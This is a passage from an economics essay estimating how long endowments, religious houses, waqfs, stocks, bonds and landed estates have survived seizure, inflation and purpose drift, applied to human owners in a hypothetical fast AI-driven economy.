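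Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models households that can buy listed AI shares but not private ones. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper, and his preface warns of errors in it. In the main calculation, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% and halves the households' share of it, so they consume 25% less. The 50% rise and the halving are both assumptions, and the halving mostly represents lost wages, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of the leak from capital. More usefully, the paper finds that if such an advance has a 1% chance of happening in each period, households want AI shares as insurance, and those shares cost about twice as much as others per dollar of dividends. Owners may therefore have to pay a lot to protect themselves from dilution.

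Governments could support people who own too little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a basic income paid from a tax on capital, which would make incomes more equal but leave ownership as unequal as before. The payment would have to rise with total capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby for smaller increases. In a fast economy, it would also have to be adjusted often. If output doubled every month and the government adjusted the payment once a year, the payment would fall to 1/4,096 of its original share of output before the first adjustment.

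### Wealth, share and control

Millidge accepts that almost all humans might live far better than they do today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Someone who only wants a comfortable retirement could accept that, provided she already owned her home or rents stayed affordable. It would matter much more to someone who wanted to influence what the economy produced, since she would be competing with owners whose wealth had grown faster. Even a large share would not guarantee her that influence, because a person can own much of the economy without making any decisions about it.

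Anthropic's ownership shows how far control can differ from share. Its seven co-founders are each worth over $20 billion, or at least $140 billion together. If nearly all of that is company stock, they own roughly 8% of a company worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), a special class of shares gives them 50.1% of the votes, so the investors who own most of the company can't outvote them. A separate trust can elect or remove a majority of the board.

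Millidge expects people to lose control of AI-run companies before they lose most of their shares in them. He also thinks human political power on Earth would outlast human economic power, and that governments would probably give some of the new wealth to people who no longer worked. Human owners would then depend more on legislatures than on their investments.

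## How long endowments, trusts and religious houses have lasted

People who founded monasteries, Islamic charitable trusts and university colleges usually wanted them to last for ever. A slow owner in a fast economy would need a claim that outlives many generations of the people who manage it, and these institutions are the closest historical match for that.

Endowments, trusts and religious houses can be compared by their hazard rates, which are the number of closures divided by the total number of years the institutions spent open. Ten closures in 5,000 years, for example, give a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and a half-life of about 350 years.

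An endowment can end because a ruler seizes it, it runs out of money, or another institution absorbs it. In purpose drift, the fund survives but its managers gradually use it for ends its founder did not intend. Historians mostly count closures, so hazard rates based on their counts almost entirely leave out drift.

### Monasteries before 1500

The best data come from the Middle Ages. Sonntag (2022), in *The Diffusion, Survival and Legacy of Medieval Consecrated Life*, compiled founding and closing dates for the houses of three religious orders up to 1500. He measured time in decades because medieval dates are too uncertain for anything finer.

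| Order | Houses founded | Closed by 1500 | House-decades | Yearly hazard | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cistercian | 722 | 61 | 22,663 | 0.027% | about 2,600 years |
| Cluniac | 1,038 | 218 | 39,344 | 0.055% | about 1,250 years |
| Carthusian | 221 | 33 | 3,522 | 0.094% | about 740 years |

The Cistercians had 61 closures in 22,663 decades, a rate of 0.27% per decade, or 0.027% a year. The half-lives are extrapolations, since the oldest of these orders had existed for only about 600 years by 1500.

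Some of the houses counted as closed survived in another form. Sonntag counts a house as dissolved if it moved to another order, or if it was a Cistercian abbey that became a priory under another abbey. When the Abbey of Saint Martial in Limoges left the Cluniacs and took its dependent houses with it, the Cluniac survival curve dropped visibly, although the monks had only changed their affiliation.

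Other losses are probably missing from the records. Sonntag suspects that historians never heard of many short-lived Cistercian and Cluniac houses, and that the Carthusians seem to have lost more houses soon after founding them only because their records are more complete. When he leaves out every house that closed within 25 years, the three orders' survival rates are about the same after 180 years.

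He also tested whether supervision helped. Cistercian abbots were supposed to attend a regular meeting at Cîteaux in Burgundy, and the abbot of each mother house was supposed to inspect its daughter houses every year. With other differences held constant, each extra 100 km from Cîteaux was associated with a dissolution rate about 13% higher. Distance from the mother house made no reliable difference. The remote abbeys were also in places such as Ireland and eastern Europe, where they could have closed for many other reasons, so this is only weak evidence that supervision kept houses open.

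A sample that ends in 1500 misses the Reformation, and the hazard looks much higher over a longer period. Sonntag reports a study by Katja Rost and colleagues of all 134 Benedictine abbeys that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The abbeys lasted 463 years on average. If the hazard was constant, it was 1/463, or 0.22% a year, which gives a half-life of about 320 years. That is eight times the Cistercian hazard, and much of the difference probably comes from the Reformation and the German states' mass closure of monasteries around 1803. Rost and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the closures to failures by the people in charge, so better managers could not have prevented most of the rest.

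### The dissolution of the English monasteries

In 1535 England had between 800 and 900 religious houses, with perhaps 12,000 monks, canons, friars and nuns. Historians often say they owned about a quarter of the country's land, though estimates vary. Many houses had been on the same site for around 400 years.

Henry VIII had already removed the monks' outside protection. An act of 1533 ended appeals to Rome, and another in 1534 made the king head of the English church. In 1535 his minister Thomas Cromwell sent some officials to look for misconduct in the monasteries and others to value every church income in the country, so the Crown knew what each house was worth before it asked Parliament for any of them.

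The first act, in 1536, closed houses with incomes below £200 a year on the grounds that small monasteries were corrupt, though it praised the large ones. Several dozen small houses paid the king for an exemption, which kept them open for at most four more years.

That autumn about 30,000 people in the north of England revolted and put monks back into some of the closed houses. They outnumbered the king's army, but their leader, Robert Aske, accepted promises of a pardon and a new parliament and sent them home. After new disturbances the next year, Henry had Aske hanged.

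The remaining abbots could surrender or risk a charge of treason, and nearly all surrendered. A second act, in 1539, confirmed the Crown's title to whatever they gave up. Monks who did not resist received pensions, typically around £5 a year, and the heads of rich houses received far more. The Crown executed the abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester. Waltham Abbey was the last to surrender, in March 1540.

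The monks tried most of their options. They paid, petitioned, rebelled, hid their silver, and leased land to friends before the commissioners arrived. Suing would not have helped, because Parliament had changed the law that a court would apply.

Henry and his advisers sold more than half of the land before he died in 1547, and the buyers' claims were much harder to undo than those of the religious houses had been. When Mary I brought Catholicism back in the 1550s, Parliament and the pope's representative agreed that the buyers could keep the land. Many of the buyers sat in Parliament. Mary refounded a handful of houses, and Elizabeth I closed them again in 1559.

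A house founded in 1150 and closed in 1539 lasted 389 years. If that was typical, the English hazard averaged 1/389, or 0.26% a year, almost ten times the Cistercian figure for the centuries before 1500. That average combines nearly four centuries of tiny risk with four final years in which closure was close to certain. Because one government closed all the houses, their closures are also much weaker evidence than 800 independent failures would be, and correlated losses of this kind need separate arithmetic.

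### Waqfs and the Egyptian seizure

Islamic law gave founders stronger formal protection. In a waqf, an owner permanently dedicates property to stated purposes, and a caretaker runs it under a deed that nobody may alter. *Keeping while Giving* (Adıgüzel and Kuran, 2024) traces the waqf to about 750, when high officials who lived on land grants feared losing everything if they fell from favour. The law treated endowed property as sacred, so a ruler who took it risked looking impious. By about 1800, waqfs owned between a quarter and a third of real estate in many parts of the Middle East.

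Adıgüzel and Kuran studied deeds registered in Istanbul from 1453 to 1923. Rulers and senior officials founded 447 waqfs there in that period, and other people founded about 17,500. The ordinary founders mainly wanted to shelter their families' wealth and to pay for prayers for their own souls. Converts to Islam, whose position was less secure, were especially likely to use a waqf as a shelter. The deeds don't record how the waqfs ended, so we can't calculate a hazard rate from them.

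The sacred status of endowments did deter rulers, but not always. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took over endowed and private estates on a large scale to support his army. The holders recovered most of this property, mainly because they outlived Mehmed. His son Bayezid II, who had to fight his brother for the throne in 1481, won support by returning it.

Muhammad Ali, who became governor of Egypt in 1805, seized endowed farmland, and the seizure lasted. He needed money for an army, and much of Egypt's farmland supported mosques, schools and the families of religious scholars but was taxed little or not at all. In 1809 he began to tax this land and told the holders to produce their title documents, but many had none that his officials would accept.

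Umar Makram, a popular leader who had helped Muhammad Ali to power, led the scholars' protest. Muhammad Ali exiled him and won over several of the scholars with favours. His officials surveyed the land again and took over most of the endowed farmland, roughly 600,000 feddans (a feddan is about an acre), or perhaps a fifth of the country's farmland. They started in Upper Egypt in 1812 and reached the Delta by 1814. The state promised to maintain the mosques and paid some compensation, but it set the amounts itself. Most endowed buildings in the towns stayed with their caretakers.

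Both the English and the Egyptian seizures began with a survey of the owners' property and ended about five years later. At k = 1,000, five subjective years take 44 calendar hours, so a human owner who was away for a weekend could miss the survey, the protests and the confiscation.

In both cases the ruler wanted the combined wealth of a whole class of owners, and the size of any one holding mattered less. Henry even started with the smallest houses. Human owners in Hanson's scenario would begin with almost everything, a much larger target than the monks' quarter of the land.

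### Universities and ancient endowments

The University of Bologna is almost a thousand years old. In *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation counts about forty other universities over 500 years old. His count includes only survivors, and estimating the rate at which universities close also requires knowing how many were founded.

Europe had between sixty and eighty universities in 1500. If there were sixty and forty of them survived for 500 years, the hazard is ln(60/40)/500, or 0.08% a year. If there were eighty and forty survived, it is 0.14%. These rates imply half-lives of about 850 and 500 years.

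That estimate is generous, because some of the surviving institutions had closed for a time. French occupiers closed the University of Cologne in 1798, and the city opened a new one in 1919 that claims the old founding date of 1388. France's revolutionary government abolished all the country's universities in 1793. In England, an act of 1545 gave Henry VIII the power to dissolve the Oxford and Cambridge colleges, but he chose not to use it.

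Rose argues that universities have lasted so long because they have to attract new students every year, so they keep adjusting what they teach. A monastery living on rents had less need to please anyone. These adjustments help a university survive, but it may stop teaching what its founder wanted taught, such as theology.

No endowed temple, school or fund from the Greco-Roman world seems to have survived as a working institution. The founders knew the risks. Pliny the Younger, a Roman lawyer and official, promised 500,000 sesterces to support children in his home town, Comum. He expected the town to waste a gift of money and neglect a gift of land. So he transferred land worth much more than that sum to the town's agent, then took it back subject to a permanent yearly charge of 30,000 sesterces. This gave whoever held the land a reason to look after it. Nobody knows how long the payments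 continued.

As a very rough estimate, about 0.5% of such endowments failed each year. At that rate, one would be expected to remain today if there were 10,000 of them 1,900 years ago and they failed independently. Both assumptions are weak, especially independence, since Christian emperors took the property of many temples within a few decades.

### Franklin's two trusts

Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years. The cities were to lend the money in sums of £15 to £60, at 5% interest, to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. Each borrower needed two guarantors and had to repay a tenth of the loan every year.

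Franklin worked out that £1,000 would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years. He expected the rest to grow to about £4 million, to be divided between the city and its state.

The supply of borrowers failed first. As factories replaced apprenticeships, few young tradesmen wanted the loans or could find guarantors. Boston's managers put most of their money into a life insurance company that paid interest. Philadelphia's managers relied more on loans and suffered from defaults. Some of Franklin's descendants sued for the Philadelphia money around 1890 and lost.

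After a century Boston had about $390,000, two-thirds of Franklin's forecast when converted at the exchange rate of his day. It used part of this to set up a trade school. In the second century Philadelphia lent mostly to home buyers. When the trusts ended, around 1990, Boston had almost $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million, compared with a forecast of roughly $18 million each. Even after inflation, both amounts were many times the original gift. Boston's money went to the trade school, and Philadelphia decided to spend its money on scholarships.

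Franklin's two trusts each lasted 200 years without being seized or going broke. But even if the risk of failure were as high as 0.75% a year, two funds would both survive that long about one time in twenty. People also talk about Franklin's trusts because they lasted, which biases the sample. The fortune of Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who died in 1919, is a less successful example. His will made most of his heirs wait until 21 years after the death of his last surviving grandchild, and they were paid in 2011. By one estimate, the fund had lost about three-quarters of its real value by then, although the American economy had grown enormously.

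### When the fund survives and its purpose does not

Franklin wanted to help young tradesmen, and his money ended up in mortgages, a technical school and scholarships. He might well have approved, but other founders would have been angrier about how their money was used.

In France, from the fourteenth century, popes and later kings rewarded allies by naming them as outside abbots, who could collect a monastery's revenue without performing the religious duties. Sonntag notes that just before the Revolution only 35 of the 237 Cistercian monasteries in France had regular abbots. The other 202, or 85%, stayed open and so would count as survivors in any table of closures. Similarly, Adıgüzel and Kuran report that influential families eventually took control of many waqfs of Ottoman rulers and officials and diverted the income to themselves.

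Mergers can also redirect a fund. In the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey closed about thirty small English monasteries, with the pope's permission, and used their income for a college at Oxford and a school at Ipswich. The property stayed in charitable use, but the monks who were supposed to pray for the donors were gone.

Whether a modern foundation has drifted from its founder's aims is usually a matter of opinion. Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that he saw little recognition of capitalism in its work, even though its money came from capitalism. The foundation's staff presumably thought they were using the money well.

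A founder can try to prevent drift with strict rules, but strict rules become obsolete. If Boston's managers could have lent only to married apprentices, most of the money would have sat idle. A vague purpose avoids this problem but gives later managers more freedom. A slow owner who only wants an income has an easier task, because they can easily check whether the money has arrived. An owner who wants a fund to serve a cause through a thousand subjective years of other people's politics would need managers who still understood the cause.

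### Estimates for saving into the distant future

Philanthropists have argued about these risks because patient investment can look very good. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of $1 growing at 5% a year to $17,000 in 200 years. With a 2% yearly risk of total loss, the investment has a 1.8% chance of lasting that long, and its average value falls to about $300. With a 0.5% yearly risk, the chance is 37% and the average is about $6,300.

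MacAskill wrote in an online exchange that he did not think the yearly chance of his funds being "appropriated (or otherwise lost)", including through harmful changes in their purpose, was as high as 2%. A critic replied that this would be a better record than any mission-driven institution had ever achieved, measured by the share of a fund still serving the founder's original mission after a century. At 2% a year, that share would be 13%.

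The monastic data support MacAskill on whether institutions stay open. Even the English houses, with the dissolution included, had an average closure hazard of about 0.25% a year. The data don't settle the critic's objection about drift, because nobody has measured drift in the same way, and judging by the French abbeys, it could be far more common than closure. The critic gave no measurements either, only a judgement about charities and religious groups.

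MacAskill thought that careful donors could do better than past ones by writing down precise values, choosing successors slowly and spreading the money across countries. The critic answered that religious orders had also had written creeds and planned successions. MacAskill added that a fund which escaped loss would grow, so saving could be worthwhile on average even if most funds failed. That argument is sound for a donor who cares only about the total good done. It is of little help to a retired human with one portfolio, who has nothing to live on if that portfolio fails.

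The 0.5% figure comes from Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, who estimated the yearly chance that a nation ceases to exist. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay by Michael Dickens, applies it to institutions. Dickens reasons that most institutions don't last as long as nations, but one designed to last might outlive its country, so perhaps the rates are similar. A rate of 0.5% a year gives a half-life of 139 years. A reader objected that this was too favourable, since countries and churches have often lasted for centuries only by changing their values completely. Dickens called his answers "extremely preliminary guesses", and in *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* he wrote that we can only speculate about expropriation and value drift.

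He also leaves partial losses out of his expropriation rate, because a fund can recover from them as long as it has something left. The difference between partial and total losses matters more in a fast economy. If investments double every month, an owner who loses half of her wealth regains it in a month, though her share of the economy will still be half what it would otherwise have been.

The debate about saving has recently moved to a much shorter period. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill now suggests that large donors invest and wait until AI progress accelerates sharply, giving perhaps 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. The post favors 30% to 50%. At a 2% risk of loss per calendar year, waiting three years carries a total risk of only about 6%. But donors who follow MacAskill's suggestion would still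 hold most of their money when AI progress accelerates, and the 2% annual rate might no longer apply then.

### Biases in the record

Historians know most about institutions that lasted long enough to keep archives. A priory that failed after ten years may have left one charter or nothing, so the estimated hazard rates for young institutions are probably too low. Rose thinks the most dangerous time comes about a generation after the founding, when an institution is no longer new but isn't yet old enough for people to treasure it. If so, a constant hazard rate understates the risk to new funds, including any trust set up for the machine age, and overstates it for old ones.

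Lists of survivors can also mislead. Rose notes that 90% of the companies over 200 years old have 300 employees or fewer. Most firms that ever existed were small, so most of the old ones would be small even if small firms were no safer.

Other errors make institutions look less durable than they are. One figure cited in these debates is that 99% of businesses and organisations end within a century, which would imply a hazard of 4.6% a year and a half-life of 15 years. But most businesses were never meant to last a century, and many end because the owner retires or sells. Trusts can also have an end date, as Franklin's did, and English and American law long restricted how far into the future a private trust could reach. These explanations don't apply to waqfs, which were perpetual by law.

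For an endowment that has to last through several centuries of politics, a closure rate of 0.2% to 0.3% a year is a better starting point than the much lower medieval figures, because it includes at least one major seizure. It doesn't count endowments that stayed open but abandoned their purpose, so a founder who cares about purpose should expect a higher failure rate.

| Institution and period | Yearly hazard | Half-life | Quality of the estimate |
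|---|---|---|---|
| Cistercian abbeys to 1500 | 0.03% | 2,600 years | Good counts, but short-lived houses and the Reformation are missing |
| Cluniac houses to 1500 | 0.06% | 1,250 years | Fair; some closures were changes of affiliation |
| Carthusian houses to 1500 | 0.09% | 740 years | Fair; fuller records but a small sample |
| European universities since 1500 | 0.08–0.14% | 500–850 years | Poor; uncertain starting number, and refounded universities count as survivors |
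| Benedictine abbeys in southern Germany and Switzerland | 0.22% | 320 years | Good coverage; assumes a constant hazard |
| English monasteries, 1150–1539 | 0.26% | 270 years | Illustrative; one event closed them all |
| Franklin's trusts, 1790–1990 | 0–0.75% | over 90 years | Very poor; two famous cases |
| Greco-Roman endowments | about 0.5% | 140 years | Very poor; guessed number, independent failures assumed |
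| Nations (Sandberg) | 0.5% | 139 years | Doubtful as a guide to endowments |
| MacAskill's own funds | below 2% | over 35 years | Personal judgement; includes harmful drift |
| Waqfs | unknown | unknown | Many founding deeds, no matching record of endings |
| Modern foundations | unknown | unknown | Too few are a century old |

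## How long private owners have kept land, shares and bonds

Most people who retired in a fast economy would depend on private property rather than an endowment. A revolution can wipe out a shareholder in a week, and inflation can steadily reduce what a bondholder's payments buy, even if every payment arrives on time for centuries.

### Stock markets

*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) has the longest comparable records, with continuous returns for 21 countries since 1900. Russia and China also had stock markets in 1900, but shareholders lost everything in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949. Two total losses in about 2,700 market-years give a hazard of 0.07% a year, well below the 0.2% to 0.3% for endowments.

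That figure is probably too low, because countries with unbroken records are the easiest to include. The Warsaw exchange closed when Germany invaded in 1939 and never reopened, according to Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets*, and Czechoslovakia's communist government abolished the Prague exchange in 1952. War and communist rule also ended share trading in Budapest, Bucharest, Belgrade and Sofia. Adding these six markets makes eight losses in roughly 3,000 market-years, or 0.27% a year. That rate is probably too high, because it adds only failed markets and leaves out small ones that survived.

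In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) collected share prices for 39 markets, including some that had shut down. Between 1921 and 1996, American prices rose 4.3% a year faster than inflation, the best result of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. These figures exclude dividends, so they describe an owner who spends her dividends. After 75 years, her American shares would be worth about 24 times as much after inflation, while shares in the median foreign market would have less than doubled.

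Researchers disagree about how much shareholders lose when a stock market fails. Jorion and Goetzmann assumed a 50% loss in an early version of their study, which NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) summarises. On that assumption, a world index returned 4.74% a year, compared with 5.35% if it counted only each market's record since its last break. Over 75 years, that difference would leave an investor in the world index with about a third less. The published version assumes a 75% loss. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, argue for 100% because the Russian and Chinese revolutions ended shareholders' rights completely.

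They would also count Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940 as total losses, although shares in those countries later had value again, because the new regimes could take anyone's property. An economic historian objected that only part of the French population lost its rights. Both sides have a point. A Jewish owner in Vienna could lose every share in 1938 while the same shares went on trading under someone else's name. This is a weakness in all these figures, because market records overstate the safety of owners whom a government has singled out, as a government of fast minds might single out humans.

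Temporary stock exchange closures are much more common than total losses. *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021) refers to 35 long closures in developed countries, which is very roughly 1% per country per year. A closure can last decades, as in Shanghai, where the exchange closed in 1941, reopened in 1946, closed again in 1949 and was not replaced until December 1990.

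The same paper estimates what happens to people who hold an investment for thirty years and reinvest the income. It joins together random stretches of history, ten years long on average, from the records of 38 countries. Domestic shares had a 13% chance of losing value after inflation, foreign shares 4%, government bonds 27% and short-term government bills 37%. In the worst 5% of cases, bonds lost at least 88% and domestic shares at least 54%. When domestic shares lost value, bonds also lost value 61% of the time.

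### Government bonds

Governments default on foreign lenders fairly often, but they usually pay something. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) covers 205 periods of default since 1815, in which lenders lost about 45% on average. If around fifty countries owed money abroad in a typical year, which is a guess, each had about a 2% chance of starting a default that year. Some countries defaulted much more often. NBER's *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk* counts ten defaults by Mexico since the 1820s, or about 5% a year. A lender who lost 45% of her remaining principal in each of ten defaults would end up with about 0.25% of the original amount.

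Foreign government bonds were a good investment for people who held bonds from many countries. Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2022), in *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, found that these bonds returned more than 6% a year after inflation between 1815 and 2016, even counting defaults, because risky governments had to offer high interest. Governments rarely repudiated their debts completely, so an owner who spread her money across countries and reinvested the interest could absorb defaults that would ruin someone living on one country's bonds.

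Governments rarely default openly on debts in their own currency, since they can let inflation reduce the real value of what they owe. From the start of 1922 to January 1924, the price of German bonds rose by more than 1.2 trillion per cent in paper marks, partly because buyers hoped for compensation. Measured in gold, the bonds lost about 98% of their value, as Anarkulova and colleagues report.

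Britain took longer to reach a similar result. The government first issued consols, bonds with no repayment date, in 1751 and redeemed the last of them in 2015, according to Amusing Planet's *The 17th Century Bond That’s Still Paying Interest* (2018). It kept its promises for 264 years, but prices rose about a hundredfold between 1914 and 2015, so a family that bought consols before the First World War and spent the interest got back about 1% of the purchasing power it had put in.

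### The dike bond of 1648

In May 1648 Niclaes de Meijer, a canon of a church in Utrecht, paid 1,000 guilders to Lekdijk Bovendams, a water board that maintained the dike along the river Lek. The board promised to pay him or any later holder of the bond 50 guilders a year forever. It spent the money on piers to stop the current from eroding a bend in the river.

The dike board's bond still pays interest. Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst explain in *Infinity has a price* that the board could levy its own taxes and order people to work on the dike in an emergency. Everyone behind the dike needed it, no matter who governed the country. When the Dutch state defaulted in 1810, after France annexed the Netherlands, the board paid its bondholders in full. Its clerks recorded each payment in the margins of the bond until 1943 and then on an attached sheet.

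Yale University bought the bond in 2003 for 24,000 euros. In 2015 a curator travelled to the Netherlands and collected twelve years' interest. College Insurrection's *Yale gets interest from 1648 Dutch bond* (2015) puts the total at 136.20 euros, or just over 11 euros a year, equal to 25 guilders when the Netherlands adopted the euro. The payment seems not to have changed since the board halved the interest rate in the seventeenth century.

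In 1648 the bond's yearly interest of fifty guilders would have hired a Dutch craftsman for about fifty days. By 2015 the interest was eleven euros a year, which paid for little more than an hour's work at the Dutch minimum wage. It lost less value measured in goods, because wages have risen much faster than prices. Yale clearly bought the bond as an antique, since it paid more than 2,000 times the yearly interest.

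Only about five such bonds are known to survive. The board presumably repaid some of the others, and people may have lost or thrown away the rest. According to 24oranges' *Dutch centuries-old bond keeps paying interest*, someone has to collect the interest at least once a generation, which is easy for a university. But if the board's staff lived at k = 1,000 and counted generations by their own lives, a 25-year generation would pass in about nine calendar days.

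### Land reform

Land can't move abroad, and everyone can see who owns a large estate. Of 27 sizeable European countries in the 1920s, eleven took most of their large private estates between 1917 and 1950: the Soviet Union, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Yugoslavia, Bulgaria and Albania. Averaged over the whole twentieth century, that is a hazard of about 0.5% a year per country. This figure leaves out eastern Germany, where the Soviet occupiers confiscated every estate over 100 hectares in 1945 without compensation.

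Small owners were not always safer than large ones. China's communists gave land to hundreds of millions of peasants around 1950 but had merged nearly all of it into collective farms by the end of 1956, so most of these new owners held their land for less than ten years.

Some reforms compensated the old owners, at least nominally. After the Second World War, Japan bought about a third of its farmland from landlords. It had fixed the price before a severe inflation, so the money was worth very little by the time many landlords received it. Mexico's slower reform moved about half the country's farmland to peasant communities over 75 years.

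### The decline of the landed aristocracy

Millidge compares human owners to the aristocrats who lost their economic dominance in the Industrial Revolution. Britain is the best test of this comparison because its landowners faced neither a political revolution nor a general confiscation.

In the 1870s, after a century of industrialisation, about 7,000 people still owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and landowners made up about half of the country's richest people. National output had doubled roughly three times over that century. In Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, the same growth would take three months.

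Farm rents in England fell by about a quarter between the late 1870s and the mid-1890s as cheap American grain arrived. In 1894 the government introduced a tax on inherited estates with a top rate of 8%, which reached 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. Many families sold land to their tenants after the First World War, and the share of farmland in England and Wales that farmers owned themselves rose from about 11% in 1914 to 36% in 1927. Historians used to say that a quarter of England changed hands in about four years, though more recent work suggests that the sales were much smaller.

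By one recent estimate, the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England. In 1873, estates of more than 1,000 acres covered a little over half of it. If these figures are comparable, which is doubtful, the old families lost about 0.4% of their land a year. Buyers paid for that land, and a family that invested the money in good shares could have ended up richer than one that kept its land.

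Landowners lost economic weight mostly because farmland became less important. In 1700 Britain's farmland was worth about four years of national income, and now it is worth less than a tenth of one year's. A family that had kept every acre would own land worth about a fortieth as much relative to the economy. Families with land where cities expanded did far better. The Grosvenors acquired the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia through a marriage in 1677, and their head, the Duke of Westminster, is still one of the richest people in Britain.

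Millidge is therefore right that a ruling class of owners can lose its dominance while the law protects its titles. The aristocrats are weaker evidence that owners of old kinds of capital always do badly, because an industry can shrink while paying its owners generously. Railways made up 63% of the American stock market in 1900 and less than 1% today, yet Dimson and colleagues found that railway shares beat the market over that period.

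Russia's nobles lost their land in two stages. They sold about half of it between the 1860s and 1914, or about 1.3% a year, often to peasants and merchants. Peasants and the new Soviet government took the rest within months in 1917 and 1918.

### The Indian princes

Assadi gives a counter-example from British India, where he says some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. This is broadly correct. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princes still ruled about two-fifths of the subcontinent, and some of their families had ruled since long before the British arrived.

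But Britain had also annexed many states. In the 1840s and 1850s it took over Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur on the grounds that their rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 it took Awadh for alleged misrule. Britain stopped annexing states after the rebellion of 1857, in which many princes had stayed loyal and been useful. The surviving houses are therefore a selected group, and the British protected them for political reasons.

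Most of what the princes held was also a right to govern and tax, which is different from private ownership of land. They gave up that right when their states merged into India, mostly in 1948 and 1949. In return they kept palaces and other personal property, and the constitution guaranteed them tax-free pensions. Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the pensions in 1971, after about 22 years, but some houses have kept private property past Assadi's date.

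### How claims shrink without a seizure

Inflation erodes the value of a claim more reliably than anything else. According to Dimson and colleagues, the American dollar has lost 97% of its purchasing power since 1900, and only two of the 35 markets they cover had lower inflation. At 2.9% annual inflation, a fixed sum loses half its value in about 24 years.

Taxes can also erode property that keeps pace with prices. British law charges many family trusts up to 6% of their value every ten years, which a well-invested trust can easily afford. Suppose a legislature of kilo-ems, which run at 1,000 times human speed, kept that rule but measured the ten years in subjective time. A trust charged the full 6% would pay a hundred times in a calendar year and keep 0.2% of what it would have had untaxed. If the economy doubled every month and the trust's investments grew with it, the trust would still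 end the year about eight times richer, compared with 4,096 times for an untaxed owner.

A debtor can also replace the terms of a debt with ones that are worse for the lender. Britain cut the interest on its consols from 3% to 2.75% in 1889 and to 2.5% in 1903, and offered to repay anyone who refused. Germany's 1948 currency reform was harsher, giving holders of government bonds one new mark for every ten old ones.

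Sometimes owners keep an asset but the law changes what they can do with it. An act of 1881 let courts set the rents that Irish landlords could charge and made it hard for them to evict tenants who paid. In 1947 Britain took away landowners' right to build on their land without permission, so a farmer near London kept his field but could build houses on it only if the state agreed. In a fast economy, such changes might be harder for a human to notice than a confiscation, because the registry would still show the same owner.

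Claims also lapse because nobody looks after them. Heirs may not know that an account exists, and under many legal systems, unclaimed property eventually goes to the state.

### Sudden losses, slow losses and absent owners

Outright losses clustered around the world wars. Of the eight stock markets that disappeared, one was lost in 1917 and the other seven during the Second World War or the communist takeovers that followed it. All eleven European land seizures began during or soon after a world war. Claims that survived lost value mostly through slow erosion. The dollar and the consol lost nearly all their value without a dramatic fall in any single year.

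There is no good estimate of how much of all property loss was sudden, and the proportion depends heavily on the asset and the country. Russian nobles parted with half their land gradually and lost the other half suddenly, while British landowners had almost no sudden losses. Slow erosion can also reverse. The value of the world's listed shares fell from 30% of global output in 1914 to 22% in 1981, then rose to 109% by 1999 (Taylor 2026, *Five Financial Eras*).

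Absent owners often did worse than those who stayed. Revolutionary France confiscated the land of nobles who fled abroad, while most of those who stayed and avoided a conviction kept theirs. Japan's land reform took all the land that absentee landlords rented out, but in most of the country it let resident landlords keep about a hectare of their rented-out land. Investment Officer lists Russia's stock market in 2022 as a total loss, which it was for most foreign investors, but Russians could trade their shares again within about a month.

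Political power also helped. Irish landlords had allies in the British Parliament, which in 1903 lent tenants the money to buy them out and added a 12% bonus to the price. The German-speaking landlords of Estonia lost their political protection when the Russian Empire fell. The new Estonian state took nearly all their estates in 1919 and later paid a small fraction of their value.

Being present did not protect owners without rights, such as Jews in Nazi Germany, who would have done better with property abroad. Foreign lenders could also protect themselves by organising. From 1868, a joint council of British bondholders negotiated with defaulting governments and tried to keep them from borrowing in London until they settled, which may help explain why lenders so rarely lost everything. Human owners in a fast economy would live in the same places as the people governing them, but they would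 miss most of the politics, much as the French nobles did from abroad.

The table gives the rates side by side. Some are chances of a sudden loss and others are rates of gradual shrinkage.

| Claim, place and period | Yearly rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stock markets, 23 countries, 1900–2025 | 0.07% | Total loss; favours countries with good records |
| The same with six eastern European markets | 0.27% | Total loss; adds only failures |
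| Stock exchanges, developed countries since the nineteenth century | about 1% | Long closure, usually followed by reopening |
| Domestic government bonds, 38 countries, 1890–2019 | 0.17% | Chance of losing at least 88% after inflation, spread over 30 years |
| Foreign government bonds, worldwide since 1815 | about 2% | Start of a default, with an average loss of 45%; guessed number of borrowers |
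| Fixed sum in dollars, United States, 1900–2025 | 2.9% | Gradual loss to inflation |
| Large estates, 27 European countries, twentieth century | 0.5% | Seizure, with little or no compensation |
| Nobles' land, Russia, 1860s–1914 | 1.3% | Gradual sale, for payment |
| Old families' land, England, 1873 to the present | 0.4% | Gradual sale and taxation; very rough |
| Farmland, Britain, 1700 to the present | 1.2% | Gradual fall in value relative to national income |

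## Calculating the chance that a claim survives

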